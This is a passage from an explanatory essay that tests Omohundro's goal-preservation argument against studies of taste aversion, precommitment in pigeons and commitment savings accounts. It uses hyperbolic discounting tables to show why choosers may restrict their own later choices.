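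Experience can also change a taste permanently. In 1978 Ilene Bernstein gave children an unfamiliar flavour of ice cream shortly before chemotherapy that made them sick. Weeks later, they were much less likely to choose that ice cream than children who hadn't had the two together. Such aversions form even in adults who know that the drug, not the food, made them ill. Their beliefs about the food are correct and their bodies have recovered, so the simplest description is that their utility function has changed.

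This doesn't refute Omohundro's argument, because nobody chose the change. The rat that steps on a pedal and comes to prefer pressing it to eating didn't choose its change either. A chess robot with a locked utility function can learn from every game without changing its goals. In a brain, the processes that learn from reward also change what the animal wants, so eating or playing always carries some risk of changing its goals.

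### Choosing now to limit a later choice

People and animals can sometimes foresee that they will make a choice they now disapprove of, and prevent it. This is called precommitment. Odysseus, for example, had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green reported in 1972 that pigeons can do something similar. Given a choice between two seconds of access to grain immediately and four seconds of access after a four-second delay, the pigeons took the smaller, earlier meal. The researchers then added an earlier choice between two keys. Pecking either key started a wait of the same length, after which the first key offered both meals and the second offered only the larger one. When the wait was short, the pigeons picked the first key and then the smaller meal. When it was long enough, they tended to pick the second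 key, which prevented them from taking the smaller meal later.

Hyperbolic discounting explains the switch, as it did for the woman who planned to eat salad but bought doughnuts. Dividing each meal's length by 1 plus its delay, both in seconds, gives these values:

| Wait before the smaller meal | Value of the smaller meal | Value of the larger meal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 2 | 0.8 |
| 3 seconds | 0.5 | 0.5 |
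| 10 seconds | 0.18 | 0.27 |

If the pigeon had a single discount factor, the extra four seconds would reduce the larger meal's relative value by the same fraction however far off the meals were. Its ranking would never reverse, and it would gain nothing from the second key. Hibbard's proof assumes that the agent's later choices will agree with its present ranking, but the pigeon's won't, so the pigeon has a reason to restrict them.

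A pigeon might also peck the second key out of habit. George Ainslie checked for this in 1974. His pigeons could peck a red key for a small immediate meal or wait for a larger one, and most pecked red on more than 95% of trials. Then he let them peck a green key beforehand, which kept the red key from appearing. Three of ten pigeons consistently did this, and they stopped when pecking green no longer affected the red key. The other seven didn't consistently peck green, even though they faced the red key on almost every trial. Even the three that did may have learned only that green leads to more food, without any idea that they would later choose badly.

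People do it more deliberately. In the Philippines, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a bank that offered customers an account from which they couldn't withdraw money until they reached a date or balance they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, so its only advantage was the restriction. They reported in 2006 that 28% of the customers offered the account accepted it. After a year, average savings had risen by about 80 percentage points more among those who got the offer than in a control group. Most customers declined, perhaps because they trusted themselves, might need the money, or didn't foresee the problem.

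Omohundro's argument applies to these people in one respect. Someone who judges the future by her present wants, and foresees that she will later act against them, has a reason to try to prevent that. Her wants may still change, because the condition of constant utility can fail in ways that she doesn't foresee or can't prevent. People also sometimes try to change their own tastes, as when a smoker takes a drug to reduce her craving for cigarettes. If her present utility function ranked smoking above health, the argument implies that she should refuse the drug. She takes it because, when she is thinking calmly, she ranks health higher and expects to give in to the craving later.

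It is hard to say which of such a person's utility functions is the present one. The woman with the electrode in her thalamus sometimes begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, and each time she soon demanded it back. She was protecting her current wants both times, first against the ones she would have a few hours later and then against the ones she had had earlier. The argument predicts her behaviour on both occasions, but only if we already know what she wants at that moment.
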